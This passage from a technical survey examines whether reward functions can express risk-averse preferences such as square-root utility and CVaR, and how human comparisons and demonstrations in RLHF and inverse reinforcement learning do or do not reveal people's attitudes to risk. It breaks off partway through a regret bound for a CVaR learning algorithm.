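The argument needs a set of steps whose weights add up to exactly the required share of the total, whatever that share is. Such a set always exists when γ is at least 0.5, and at 0.5 finding it amounts to writing the share in binary. Below 0.5, some shares can't be reached. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs the condition on γ, but the theorem fails at γ = 0.1. There, step rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 order all sequences the same way as step rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, though neither reward is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. In both cases, the first step at which two sequences differ decides which has the higher return, because all later steps together are worth at most 0.11, which is less than the gap between any two step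 rewards. This exception matters little in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

The theorem rules out the standard risk-averse utilities. If γ is at least 0.5 and R₁ does not value all policies equally, no Markov reward has any of these as its return:

- −exp(αG₁) for any α other than 0, which includes exponential utility;
- G₁ to the power 1 − α, for positive α other than 1, which includes the square root;
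- ln G₁;
- G₁ − αG₁² for positive α, if no return exceeds 1/(2α), the point where the quadratic turns down.

Applying the square root to each payment instead of the total makes the agent averse to variation in each payment, however much it already has. In the two-step example, the safe action would then give a reward of 2 and the gamble an average of 1.58, so the agent would choose the safe action after either draw. But an agent that cares about the square root of its total should gamble after a 6.

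### Impossible sequences and larger states

Skalse and Abate themselves raise the objection that the theorem compares all conceivable sequences, including many that a given environment could never produce. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state reveals the whole history, so a Markov reward can turn the return into any function one likes. They reply that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to build such a reward, which reinforcement learning tries to avoid. The reward would also not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

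This reply is much weaker against a designer who adds the running return to the state, because an agent can add up its own rewards in any environment without knowing how that environment works. The theorem does not rule out this approach, because it assumes that all sequences matter, including those in which the recorded running return changes arbitrarily. Such sequences cannot occur in any environment, so the designer loses nothing by ignoring them.

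On the augmented state, and without discounting, each step can pay the increase in utility,

u(w + r) − u(w),

where w is the running return and r is the new payment. Over an episode these increments add up to u(return) − u(0), so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility. For square-root utility in the two-step example, the rewards are:

| | After a draw of 0 | After a draw of 6 |
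| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the draw itself | 0 | 2.45 |
| Reward for the safe 4 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Average reward for the gamble | 1.58 | 0.78 |

The agent plays safe after a 0 and gambles after a 6. The expected square root of its total is 2.61, the highest of any policy. Winning the gamble adds 3.16 to the square root if the agent has nothing and 1.55 if it has 6, but a Markov reward on the original state has to give both wins the same number.

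A trajectory reward achieves the same result more directly, by assigning the square root of the return once at the end. Either way, the expected reward ranks every policy correctly, so it expresses square-root utility in the strong sense. The earlier reward could not do this because it was restricted to the original state.

### What the axioms require

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies all the preferences that a trajectory reward can express. It concerns lotteries whose outcomes are complete histories. A person's preferences rank these lotteries by the expected value of some score on histories if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles. The third is the independence axiom from Hammond's argument, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) likens to cancelling a common term from both sides of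 an equation. Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that any score assigned to histories can be turned into step rewards by setting each step's reward to the resulting change in the score. In general, this reward depends on the entire history. Square-root utility is a convenient case because one number summarises everything in the history that affects the reward.

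A reward that ignores the past requires a further axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, propose memorylessness, which requires that putting the same past in front of two continuations never changes which one is better. Square-root utility violates it, because the safe 4 is better than the gamble on its own but worse when a payment of 6 comes first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy memorylessness and the four earlier axioms exactly when one can compute the utility of a history step by step as

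u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. In an ordinary undiscounted sum, every multiplier is 1. That requires a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the past may not even change how much better one continuation is than another.

Exponential utility of the undiscounted return satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. We can write it as 1 − exp(−λ × return) without changing how it ranks lotteries. A payment of r then gives a reward of 1 − exp(−λr) and multiplies all later utility by exp(−λr). With λ = 0.1, a payment of 6 gives 0.45 and multiplies later utility by 0.55. The safe 4 beats the gamble by 0.0136 after a 0 and by 0.0075 after a 6. The safe action is better in both cases, so a Markov policy is enough. But gambling loses more expected utility after a 0 than after a 6, so exponential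 utility gives different values to the two policies that respond to the draw. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) likewise notes that applying exponential utility to additive rewards amounts to using multiplicative ones.

Whether this counts as a Markov reward depends on the kind of discounting allowed. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step between 0 and 1. They prove that a Markov reward with such a discount can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step t before two continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), which depends only on t.

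Exponential utility passes this test if the agent observes its payments and none of them is negative, because the multiplier exp(−λr) then lies between 0 and 1. Negative payments give multipliers above 1, which are allowed both by Pitis and by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because they keep the discount factor fixed and apply the utility to the discounted return.

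Discounting reverses which utilities are easy to handle. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents that track their running return, which it calls the stock. It shows that an expected-utility preference satisfies the fifth axiom exactly when the utility is "indifferent to γ", which roughly means that multiplying all amounts by the discount factor γ doesn't change the ranking of lotteries. Square-root utility has this property, since multiplying every amount by γ multiplies every square root by √γ. Exponential utility doesn't, because shrinking the amounts has the same effect as lowering λ.

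In 2021, Abel and colleagues started from a set of acceptable policies instead of preferences over histories. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates their result that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can rank strictly above all other policies. In one of the counterexamples, a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in two states, no matter which action goes with which state, so the right action in one state depends on the action in the other. CVaR creates the same kind of dependence between the two draws in the two-step example.

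### Why no reward ranks policies by CVaR

Suppose that a designer may score complete episodes in any way at all, using every detail of the history. Each draw occurs half the time, so the expected score is the sum of one part for episodes that start with a 0 and another for episodes that start with a 6. Let d₀ be the change in expected score if the agent gambles after a 0 instead of playing safe, and let d₆ be the corresponding change after a 6. At level 0.5, always playing safe has a CVaR of 4. To match the ranking by CVaR, the score must satisfy three conditions:

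- d₀ > 0, because gambling only after a 0 raises the CVaR to 5;
- d₆ = 0, because gambling only after a 6 leaves it at 4;
- d₀ + d₆ < 0, because gambling after both draws lowers it to 3.

No two numbers can do this, so even a trajectory reward cannot rank these four policies by CVaR. Adding more history to the state does not help.

CVaR violates the independence axiom, which requires the ranking of choices after a 0 not to depend on what happens in the other half of the episodes. Gambling after a 0 raises CVaR by 1 if the agent plays safe after a 6, but lowers it by 1 if the agent gambles there too. The same violation caused the earlier reversal, in which the gamble ranked below a sure 4 until each was mixed half and half with a sure 10.

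The target formula for CVaR explains the reversal. For a fixed target b, the formula is the expected value of a score on returns, so it satisfies independence. But CVaR uses the best target for each lottery. The best target is 4 for a sure 4 and 10 for a sure 10. No single target is best for both, and the CVaR of their mixture is 4 instead of the average, 7. For the gamble, all targets from 0 to 10 are equally good, so a target of 10 is best for both the gamble and a sure 10, and the CVaR of their mixture equals the average, 5.

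A designer could settle on one target and use the score

10 − 2(10 − X)+,

where X is the return. In the two-step example, this picks the right policy:

| Policy | CVaR at 0.5 | Expected score with target 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble only after 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always safe | 4 | 4 |
| Always gamble | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble only after 6 | 4 | 2 |

The score works only in the weak sense, because it ranks the last policy last, while under CVaR that policy ties for second place.

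The score also fails when the environment changes. If there is no first draw and the agent chooses between the safe 4 and the gamble, the safe 4 scores −2 and the gamble scores 0 on average. The agent therefore gambles and gets a CVaR of 0 when it could have had 4. If the first draw pays 10 or 16 instead of 0 or 6, every episode reaches the target and all policies tie, although the best plan is the same as before. The remaining-target algorithm avoids these failures by searching for the target again in each environment. Since the right target is found through planning, the designer cannot write it into the reward beforehand.

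### Variance, hard limits and ruin

Penalising variance creates the same difficulty. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example like Mannor and Tsitsiklis's, in which the agent has to offset its first draw and so must remember it. They attribute the difficulty to a violation of the fifth axiom and propose enlarging the state.

That diagnosis is incomplete, because a penalty on variance also violates independence. With a penalty weight of 0.05, a sure 4 scores 4 and an even gamble on 0 or 10 scores 3.75. If each is mixed 50/50 with a sure 10, the ranking reverses, with the gamble's mixture scoring 6.5625 and the other 6.55. A larger state can make the right policy optimal in a particular environment, but no reward on that state ranks all lotteries as the criterion does.

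Hard limits on expected harm also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one expected reward while keeping a second at or above 0. The agent prefers a lottery that meets this limit to one that doesn't. But mixing each with the same third lottery can bring both mixtures within the limit, and the agent may then prefer the mixture containing the lottery that broke it, because its first expected reward is higher. Nested CVaR equals static CVaR in a one-step episode, so it also violates independence, even though a Markov policy can optimise it.

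Some cautious preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity. Suppose an agent first minimises its chance of ending at 0 and only then maximises its mean return. In the two-step example it gambles only after a 6, which gives a mean of 7.5 and no chance of ending at 0. This agent prefers a sure 16 to a sure 4, and a sure 4 to a sure 0. Yet no mixture of 16 and 0 is exactly as good as the 4, because any chance of 0, however small, makes the mixture worse than the 4.

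*Beyond Scalar Rewards* develops an axiomatic framework for such ranked objectives, and Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward cannot express a ranked list of expected rewards except in degenerate cases. A large penalty may be enough to express such an objective in the weak sense. Any penalty above 2 for ending with nothing gives the right policy here, but a larger prize or a smaller chance of ruin would require a larger penalty.

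For undiscounted returns, the cases compare as follows:

| Objective | Axiom it violates | What can express the full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected return | None | Markov reward |
| Exponential utility | Additivity | Markov reward with a multiplier on later rewards |
| Square-root utility | Memorylessness | Trajectory reward, or Markov reward with the running return in the state |
| Avoid ruin first, then maximise the mean | Continuity | Two rewards in order of priority |
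| CVaR, or mean minus a multiple of variance | Independence | No reward |

### Is the fault in the reward or in the preference?

One response to these results is that a preference that breaks the axioms is not a rational goal, so a reward need not express it. Bowling and colleagues say, more cautiously, that their theorem states the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes designers responsible for knowing which goals they exclude when they choose to work with a reward.

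Whether the failure of reward functions to express CVaR counts against CVaR or against rewards depends on whether one accepts the independence axiom. Someone who agrees with Hammond in the debate over keeping a plan will count it against CVaR, while someone who agrees with Machina can count it against rewards. Square-root utility raises no such dispute because it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Rewards can therefore express some risk-averse preferences.

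The distinction matters when learning a reward from people. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and warns that many reward-learning methods assume the objective is a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate make the same point about methods like that of Christiano and colleagues. If a person values a total return by its square root, a Markov reward on the original state will misrepresent those preferences however much data the learner collects. Giving the reward model the running return fixes this. If the person cares about CVaR, the learner also has to change the objective it maximises.

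## What human comparisons reveal about attitudes to risk

A learner can account for a person's risk aversion only if that aversion affects the person's judgements. In most human feedback, people compare finished behaviour, where the outcome of every gamble is already settled. Suppose three judges face the second choice of the two-step example, between a safe 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, with nothing else at stake. A risk-neutral judge gambles, while a judge with square-root utility and a judge who cares about CVaR at level 0.5 both take the 4. But if the same judges compare three finished episodes with totals of 10, 4 and 0, they all rank them in that order.

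A judge who uses CVaR is the hardest to recognise. The return of a finished episode is certain, so its CVaR equals that return at every level α. Labels on finished episodes therefore contain no information about α, even if judges could report exactly how much better they find one episode than another.

### What a ranking settles

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which rewards a learner can't tell apart because they would produce the same data. In some environments, noise-free comparisons determine the reward up to its scale. In others, stretching or squeezing the rewards doesn't change the comparisons, as long as the order of the rewards and the position of zero stay the same. Stretching can change which policy is best when outcomes are random. Most of the data sources they study are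 enough to find the best policy in the environment where the learner collected the data, but noise-free comparisons are an exception.

A learner that cannot identify the reward still produces one, and its other assumptions then determine the attitude to risk. Suppose the square-root judge ranks complete episodes of the two-step example without error, and the learner fits a reward that adds up over steps. The fitted reward is 0 for a draw of 0 or a second payment of 0, *a* for a draw of 6, *b* for a payment of 4, and *c* for a payment of 10.

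- A draw of 0 followed by 4 gives a total of 4, which ranks below a draw of 6 followed by 0. So b < a.
- A draw of 0 followed by 10 ties with a draw of 6 followed by 4. So c = a + b.

Together these give c > 2b, so the gamble's average reward, c/2, is higher than the safe action's b. An agent trained on these rewards would therefore gamble every time. The judge who supplied the ranking would prefer always playing safe, which has an expected square root of 2.58, against 2.40 for always gambling. This fits Skalse and Abate's theorem that a Markov reward cannot express a nonlinear function of the return. Even a perfect ranking of totals can lead the learner to a risk-neutral objective with high confidence, whatever the judge's attitude to risk.

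### How label noise supplies a scale

Human judges make mistakes and disagree, and the Bradley–Terry model uses how often they disagree to estimate how far apart two scores are. Skalse and colleagues show that if the noise has exactly the Bradley–Terry form with a known strength, and people compare every possible pair of segments many times, the labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Noisy labels then contain more information than perfect ones, which reveal only the order of the segments.

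Suppose people prefer a total of 4 to a total of 0 in 88% of labels. The log-odds are ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so the fitted score for a total of 4 is about 2 higher than the score for a total of 0. The next table shows how the result depends on the comparison between 10 and 4.

| 4 preferred to 0 | 10 preferred to 4 | Fitted scores of 0, 4 and 10 | Average score of the gamble | Better action |
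| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | 77% | 0, 2.0, 3.2 | 1.6 | Safe 4 |
| 88% | 95% | 0, 2.0, 4.9 | 2.5 | Gamble |

The scores in the first row are close to the square roots of the totals, and those in the second row are close to half the totals. If the Bradley–Terry assumption is right, the labels distinguish a square-root judge from a risk-neutral one.

The difference comes entirely from how often people call 4 better than 10. The gamble has the higher expected score exactly when people prefer 10 to 4 more consistently than they prefer 4 to 0. This holds for any noise model in which the probability of preferring one outcome to another is the same increasing function of their score difference for every pair. The agent's attitude to risk therefore depends on which comparison people get wrong more often.

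People can get a comparison wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. If careless contractors press the wrong key 5% of the time on both pairs and otherwise answer correctly, the two gaps are equal, and the fitted scores rate the gamble exactly as good as the safe 4, whether the contractors love or hate gambling. If 10 and 4 are harder to tell apart on the screen than 4 and 0, the fitted scores will look risk-averse. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that other kinds of noise may not reveal distances.

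Even a sensible correction for carelessness can have a large effect on the fitted scores. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so people would pick the better episode in at most 95% of labels, however large its advantage. If the observed rate is 95%, the gap between the scores for 10 and 4 is then infinite, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 2.9. An agent that maximised the expected fitted score would give up the safe 4 for any chance of 10, however small. In practice, regularisation keeps the score finite, so its strength would help determine how much risk the agent takes.

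The estimates also need a lot of data. With 100 labels on each pair, the 11-point difference between 88% and 77% is only about twice its standard error of about 5 percentage points. A reward model can pool information from many similar pairs, but this relies on the assumption that people make errors in the same way across all of them.

### Strength of preference and aversion to risk

Even if the noise measures how strongly people prefer one finished episode to another, that strength of preference is not the same as their attitude to gambles. Dyer and Sarin drew this distinction in decision analysis in 1982. They use a value function to describe how strongly a person prefers one sure outcome to another, and a utility function to describe choices between lotteries. They measure risk aversion by how much the utility function bends relative to the value function.

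For example, someone might feel that going from 0 to 4 is a larger improvement than going from 4 to 10, and still accept any gamble that raises their average satisfaction. Someone else might value every unit equally but hate uncertainty. Comparisons of sure outcomes would reveal the first person's diminishing satisfaction but not the second person's aversion to uncertainty.

The problem remains even if we know exactly how a person ranks lotteries. We can describe the square-root judge by the expected square root of the return, or by its certainty equivalent, which is the square of that number. Both rank all lotteries identically. If the judge's errors depend on differences in expected square root, the gaps between 0, 4 and 10 are 2 and 1.16, and the fitted scores favour the safe 4. If the errors depend on differences in certainty equivalent, the gaps are in the ratio 4 to 6, and the fitted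 scores favour the gamble. Preferences do not determine the errors, so the same preferences can produce opposite labels.

Asking people about lotteries avoids this confusion between sure outcomes and gambles, but label noise can still distort the answer. Wilcox (2011) and Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) studied economists' random-utility models, which add random errors to the expected utility of each option. In many such models, a more risk-averse person can be *less* likely to choose the safe option. We can see this by giving a judge the exponential utility (1 − exp(−λx))/λ and Bradley–Terry noise of fixed strength:

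| λ | Predicted chance of choosing the safe 4 over the gamble |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 27% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 56% |

As λ grows, all utilities shrink towards zero, so the differences between them eventually become small relative to the fixed amount of noise. If people choose the safe 4 in 62% of labels, they could be mildly risk-averse, with λ of about 0.17, or very risk-averse, with λ = 1.

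To fix this, Wilcox divides the difference in utility by the range of utilities at stake in each choice. Apesteguia and Ballester show that one can instead put the randomness into the risk parameter. In this example, the judge would draw a new λ for each choice and take the safe 4 whenever λ exceeds the break-even value of 0.082. Judges with a higher typical λ then choose the safe option more often, as they should. The Bradley–Terry model is of the kind that Wilcox, Apesteguia and Ballester criticise, so a developer who fits one to comparisons of gambles should check for this reversal.

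### What a short clip hides

The judges in Christiano and colleagues' experiments saw clips of one to two seconds, so they did not see how much reward the agent had earned before the clip began. They were also told to disregard the past. Contractors who compared Atari clips were to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent got into its situation or whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level.

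Ignoring the number of lives was a reasonable way to compare clips that start from different situations. A judge who rewarded an agent for having more lives would give its latest actions credit for earlier luck. But an agent with three lives left can sensibly take risks that an agent on its last life should avoid, and it cannot learn this from judgements that ignore the number of lives.

The policy had no access to the score either. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the game's score display so that the reward model could not read the reward off the screen, and the policy took the same images as input.

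In the two-step example, suppose the judge's utility is the square root of the total payment, but the clips show only the second payment and the judge treats each clip as if the agent started with nothing. With Bradley–Terry noise, the fitted scores for the possible second payments are 0, 2 and 3.2. The agent therefore chooses the safe option after either first draw, although the judge would prefer it to gamble after drawing a 6.

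Showing the judge the whole episode doesn't help if the reward model still scores only the second payment. Suppose both episodes begin with a 0 in half of the comparisons and with a 6 in the other half. The judge prefers a second payment of 4 to one of 0 in 88% of labels after a 0, but in only 67% after a 6, because an agent with 6 gains less from another 4. The average is 78%, and the corresponding average for 10 over 4 is 73%. The fitted scores for payments of 0, 4 and 10 are therefore about 0, 1.2 and 2.2, and the agent again chooses the safe option after either draw.

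Some of the robotics instructions included a preference that looks like risk aversion. In a task where a robot arm has to stay close to a target, contractors were told to rate an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout above one that was near for a while and far for a while. A reward model can fit this preference by penalizing each further unit of distance more than the last. But the agent averages the same reward over chance events, so it will also prefer a certain intermediate distance to a coin toss between near and far. The contractors expressed a dislike of variation over time, and an additive reward turns it into a dislike of risk. The two attitudes may go together for a robot arm, but a person who wants a steady income might still be willing to gamble on how large it is.

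Developers still have good reasons to use short clips. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and they chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that asked about whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time. A developer who wants to learn how past results should affect present risks would have to give up some of this efficiency or show the running return beside each clip.

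### Reward models that read the whole trajectory

If judges do see complete episodes, the reward model needs some way to use what came earlier. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the reward depend on a hidden state h as well as the current state and action. The score of an episode is

G = Σ over t of R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

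The learner has to find both the reward R and the rule δ that updates the hidden state. Early and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which processes the episode in order and keeps a running summary of it. They train the network on a numerical score for each complete episode instead of pairwise comparisons. In the two-step example, the hidden state could record the first draw.

Early and colleagues' first design predicts a score for the episode so far and takes each step's reward to be the change in that score. This resembles rewarding the agent with the increase in its utility. This design often predicted step rewards poorly, probably because training never used those rewards directly. They therefore had the network output a reward at each step and trained it so that the sum of these rewards matched the label. A further version also passes the latest state and action directly to the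 part of the network that computes the reward, so that the hidden state can be used to represent the past.

They tested the models on five tasks in which the same position can deserve different rewards. In one, treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. In another, the treasure's value grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone. In the most complex task, a simulated spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 time steps, then take off and hover. Agents trained with the learned models did as well as, and sometimes better than, agents that had direct access to the true hidden state and reward. All the labels came from programmed reward functions, so the experiments show that the networks can recover how reward depends on past events, but not that human labels contain this dependence.

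A better reward model is not enough if the policy sees only the current state. Suppose the model has learned the square-root judge's rewards exactly:

| | After a draw of 0 | After a draw of 6 | Average over both draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| Gamble | 1.58 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

A Markov policy that does not observe the draw can depend only on the averages, so it always chooses the safe option, as it would have with the simpler reward model. Early and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent the hidden state along with the current state.

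Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also process whole trajectories. The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues (2023) is trained on pairwise comparisons and learns how much weight each step should have in the judgement. Early and colleagues preferred recurrent networks because transformers have no direct counterpart to a hidden state carried forward in time. A developer who uses a transformer as the reward model therefore needs another way to give the policy information about the past, such as including the trajectory in its input.

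A model flexible enough to represent the running return can also represent the judge's biases. Early and colleagues mention anchoring and the peak–end rule, under which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. The hidden state may then encode a bias that the judge would not endorse, and the agent will act on it. Using the whole trajectory also does not solve the problem of scale. The square-root judge could label episodes with their totals or with a feeling of satisfaction, and the model would learn whichever the judge used, but neither number has to match the judge's choices between gambles.

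### Asking before the outcome is known

Judging finished episodes can mislead a learner in another way if the reward model's input includes the action but not its outcome. Suppose people compare the safe 4 with the gamble after the coin toss, and make no errors. They prefer the gamble in the half of comparisons where it yields 10, and the safe 4 in the half where the gamble yields 0. The model therefore gives both actions the same score, whatever the judges think of risk.

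If the gamble instead pays 5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1,000, it beats the safe 4 in 60% of labels, so the model gives it the higher score. Yet any of the three judges would refuse it before the toss. The model's scores reflect how often an action comes out ahead, but not the size of the gains and losses. Scoring the outcome instead of the action prevents this error, but only if the reward model's input includes the outcome.

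The direct remedy is to ask people about the gamble itself. Kaufmann and colleagues give a table of ten example types of feedback used in RLHF, from comparisons of trajectories to corrections and natural language, but none involves comparing lotteries explicitly. Preferences between actions come closest, because a person who chooses an action before seeing its result is choosing between the lotteries that follow, if they know the odds.

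For the two-step example, one could ask what chance of 10, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as a sure 4. The judges would answer as follows:

| Judge | Chance of 10 that is as good as a sure 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 0.40 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Square-root utility | 0.63 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 0.70 |

For a judge with expected-utility preferences, the answer is the score of 4 on a scale where 0 scores 0 and 10 scores 1. The learner can get this score without assuming anything about errors. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noise-free comparisons of lotteries over trajectories determine the return up to a shift and a change of scale, neither of which matters for choosing a policy.

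One answer cannot show whether the judge has expected-utility preferences, because a judge who ranks options by CVaR at a level of about 0.61 would also answer 0.63. A second question can distinguish this judge from the square-root judge. It offers the same two options, but the judge now receives 10 with probability one half and the chosen option otherwise. The independence axiom requires the same answer to both questions, so the square-root judge still says 0.63. The CVaR judge now says 0.40, because the added outcome of 10 makes up part of the worst 61% of outcomes. A developer can therefore use the second question to learn whether any reward can express the judge's preferences, or whether the agent needs a different objective.

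Such questions are easy to write for sums of money, but the possible outcomes of a robot's actions are hard to list. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulate a robot that moves among pedestrians. For each of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, they run 50 simulations and treat the results as that action's lottery. Each outcome's score is a weighted sum of five features, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Artificial users then choose between actions, with Bradley–Terry noise.

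Some of these users maximise expected score. Others follow cumulative prospect theory, a version of the theory that best fitted Heimer and colleagues' betting data, in which people also feel losses more than gains. The function that gives unlikely outcomes their extra weight is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

With γ = 0.5, the value for the most risk-sensitive users, a collision that is the worst outcome and occurs in one run out of 50 gets a weight of about 14% instead of 2%. A learner that assumes expected utility would have to treat the collision as about seven times as bad as it is to explain the user's caution. This estimate may predict choices well where collisions are rare, but it would exaggerate the user's caution where they are common.

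Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the artificial users' choices. The expected-score learner assumes that users maximise expected score, while the prospect-theory learner estimates the feature weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. They measured how much value each learner's chosen action lost in new scenes. When the users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better, and the expected-score learner's loss stayed high as data grew. When the users maximised expected score, the expected-score learner did best, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made its learning less efficient.

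The experiment tests each learner on users who fit one of the two models exactly, so it measures how much worse a learner does with the wrong model but doesn't test which model fits people. Tung and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave tests on human subjects to future work. They also say that using prospect theory to learn rewards from preferences is underexplored.

Their measure of success also evaluates actions by the user's own model, including its exaggerated weight on rare events. The robot should respect that weight if the person overweights a collision because it is terrible, but someone who misjudges small probabilities might prefer a robot that uses the true ones. Estimating the feature weights separately from the probability weights at least makes it possible to choose which probabilities the robot uses.

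### Inferring risk attitudes from behaviour

People also reveal their attitude to risk by the gambles they take. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that the person maximises expected return. Someone who does so is indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, so a learner cannot tell from their behaviour which of the two an action gives. A reward learned from them may have the right average but the wrong spread, which makes it unsuitable for training a risk-averse agent.

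Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, instead assume that the person maximises the expected utility of the total return. They take the reward as known and try to learn the utility. Their model allows behaviour to depend on the return so far. For example, they expect most people to take a sure 50 euros over a chance of 150 if they have nothing, but to gamble if they already have 1,000.

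If nothing in the environment is random, every increasing utility leads to the same best behaviour, so watching the person reveals nothing about their attitude to risk, just as with finished episodes. Adding randomness helps, but one environment is rarely enough to identify their utility. Suppose someone in the two-step example plays safe after a 0 and gambles after a 6, and their utility is the return raised to some power. Any power between about 0.17 and 0.76 fits these choices, but different powers in that range can lead to different choices in new gambles. For example, given a choice between a sure 4 and a 60% chance of 10, a person with a power of 0.5 takes the 4, while one with a power of 0.7 gambles.

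Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can both explain a person's behaviour in one environment but have no optimal policy in common in another, even if only the probabilities or only the rewards have changed. Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly optimal for one utility can be clearly bad for the other. They also prove that seeing all of the person's optimal policies in every possible environment of a given size identifies the utility exactly, as long as there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. No one could collect that much data, but the result shows that observing a person in varied environments can narrow the range of utilities that fit their behaviour.

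A learner can also fit the wrong kind of preference. In the two-step example, someone who maximises the score with a fixed target of 10 behaves exactly like someone who follows the best plan for CVaR at level 0.5. A learner could tell them apart only by observing their choices under different payments.

To check whether people's choices depend on the running return, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that varied with the money collected so far. This is suggestive, but the choices were hypothetical, and the questions listed different amounts already collected, which may have encouraged participants to vary their answers. When Lazzati and Metelli ran one of their learning algorithms on these answers, it worked fastest with very large adjustments to the utility. They attribute this partly to the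 many utilities that fit behaviour in a single environment.

Earlier work on risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning modelled the person in other ways. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Majumdar and colleagues introduced the problem in 2017, using coherent risk measures (a class that includes CVaR) in a setting simpler than a general decision process. Singh and colleagues extended this to nested decisions in 2018. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) used prospect theory. Cheng and colleagues (2023) used CVaR and proposed a way to design new environments that narrow down the person's risk attitude.

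These models assume that the person's policy is Markov, which can hide evidence of the person's attitude to risk. In the two-step example, one person might gamble only after a 0 and another only after a 6. Each has a clear preference after each draw, opposite to the other person's. But both gamble in half of all episodes, so if a learner ignores the draw, both people seem indifferent between the gamble and the safe 4.

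In RLHF the reward is also unknown, and Lazzati and Metelli leave learning reward and utility together to future work. A developer may not need to separate the two if the set of outcomes is fixed. If the person has expected-utility preferences, their choices between lotteries determine a single score for each complete episode, which combines how much they value the outcome with how they feel about risk. The developer does need to separate reward from utility to apply the same attitude to risk in a task with different outcomes, because the old scores don't cover those outcomes.

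## Algorithms that learn risk-averse policies from comparisons

Some algorithms take the risk measure as given and learn the rest from comparisons. Three of them have a bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during training. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses nested CVaR, also called iterated CVaR. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm works with nested or static measures, and Ni and Lai's uses static CVaR and allows for false labels.

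| | Comparison in each episode | Reward | What the policy uses | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | New episode against one fixed episode | Sum of step rewards | State and time step | Nested CVaR |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two new episodes against each other | Weighted sum of known features of the whole episode | All past states and actions | Nested or static, including CVaR |
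| Ni and Lai | New episode against one fixed episode, with some labels flipped | Sum of step rewards, linear in known features | State, time step and remaining target | Static CVaR |

All three assume that the probability of a person preferring one finished episode to another is a known function, such as Bradley–Terry, of the difference in total reward. The agent never sees a numerical reward. After each episode, it receives one label and narrows down the set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. If it doesn't know the transition probabilities, it narrows those down too.

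### Nested CVaR from comparisons with a fixed episode

Chen and colleagues' algorithm first runs an arbitrary policy once and stores the resulting episode as a reference. After that, the agent repeatedly plans with whichever plausible reward and transition probabilities give the highest nested CVaR, runs the resulting policy, and asks a person to compare the new episode with the reference. If those estimates are too optimistic, the data will eventually rule them out.

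For K episodes of H steps each, Chen and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

√(K H³ / α^(H+1)) × ( √(H D_P) + √(D_R / m) ),

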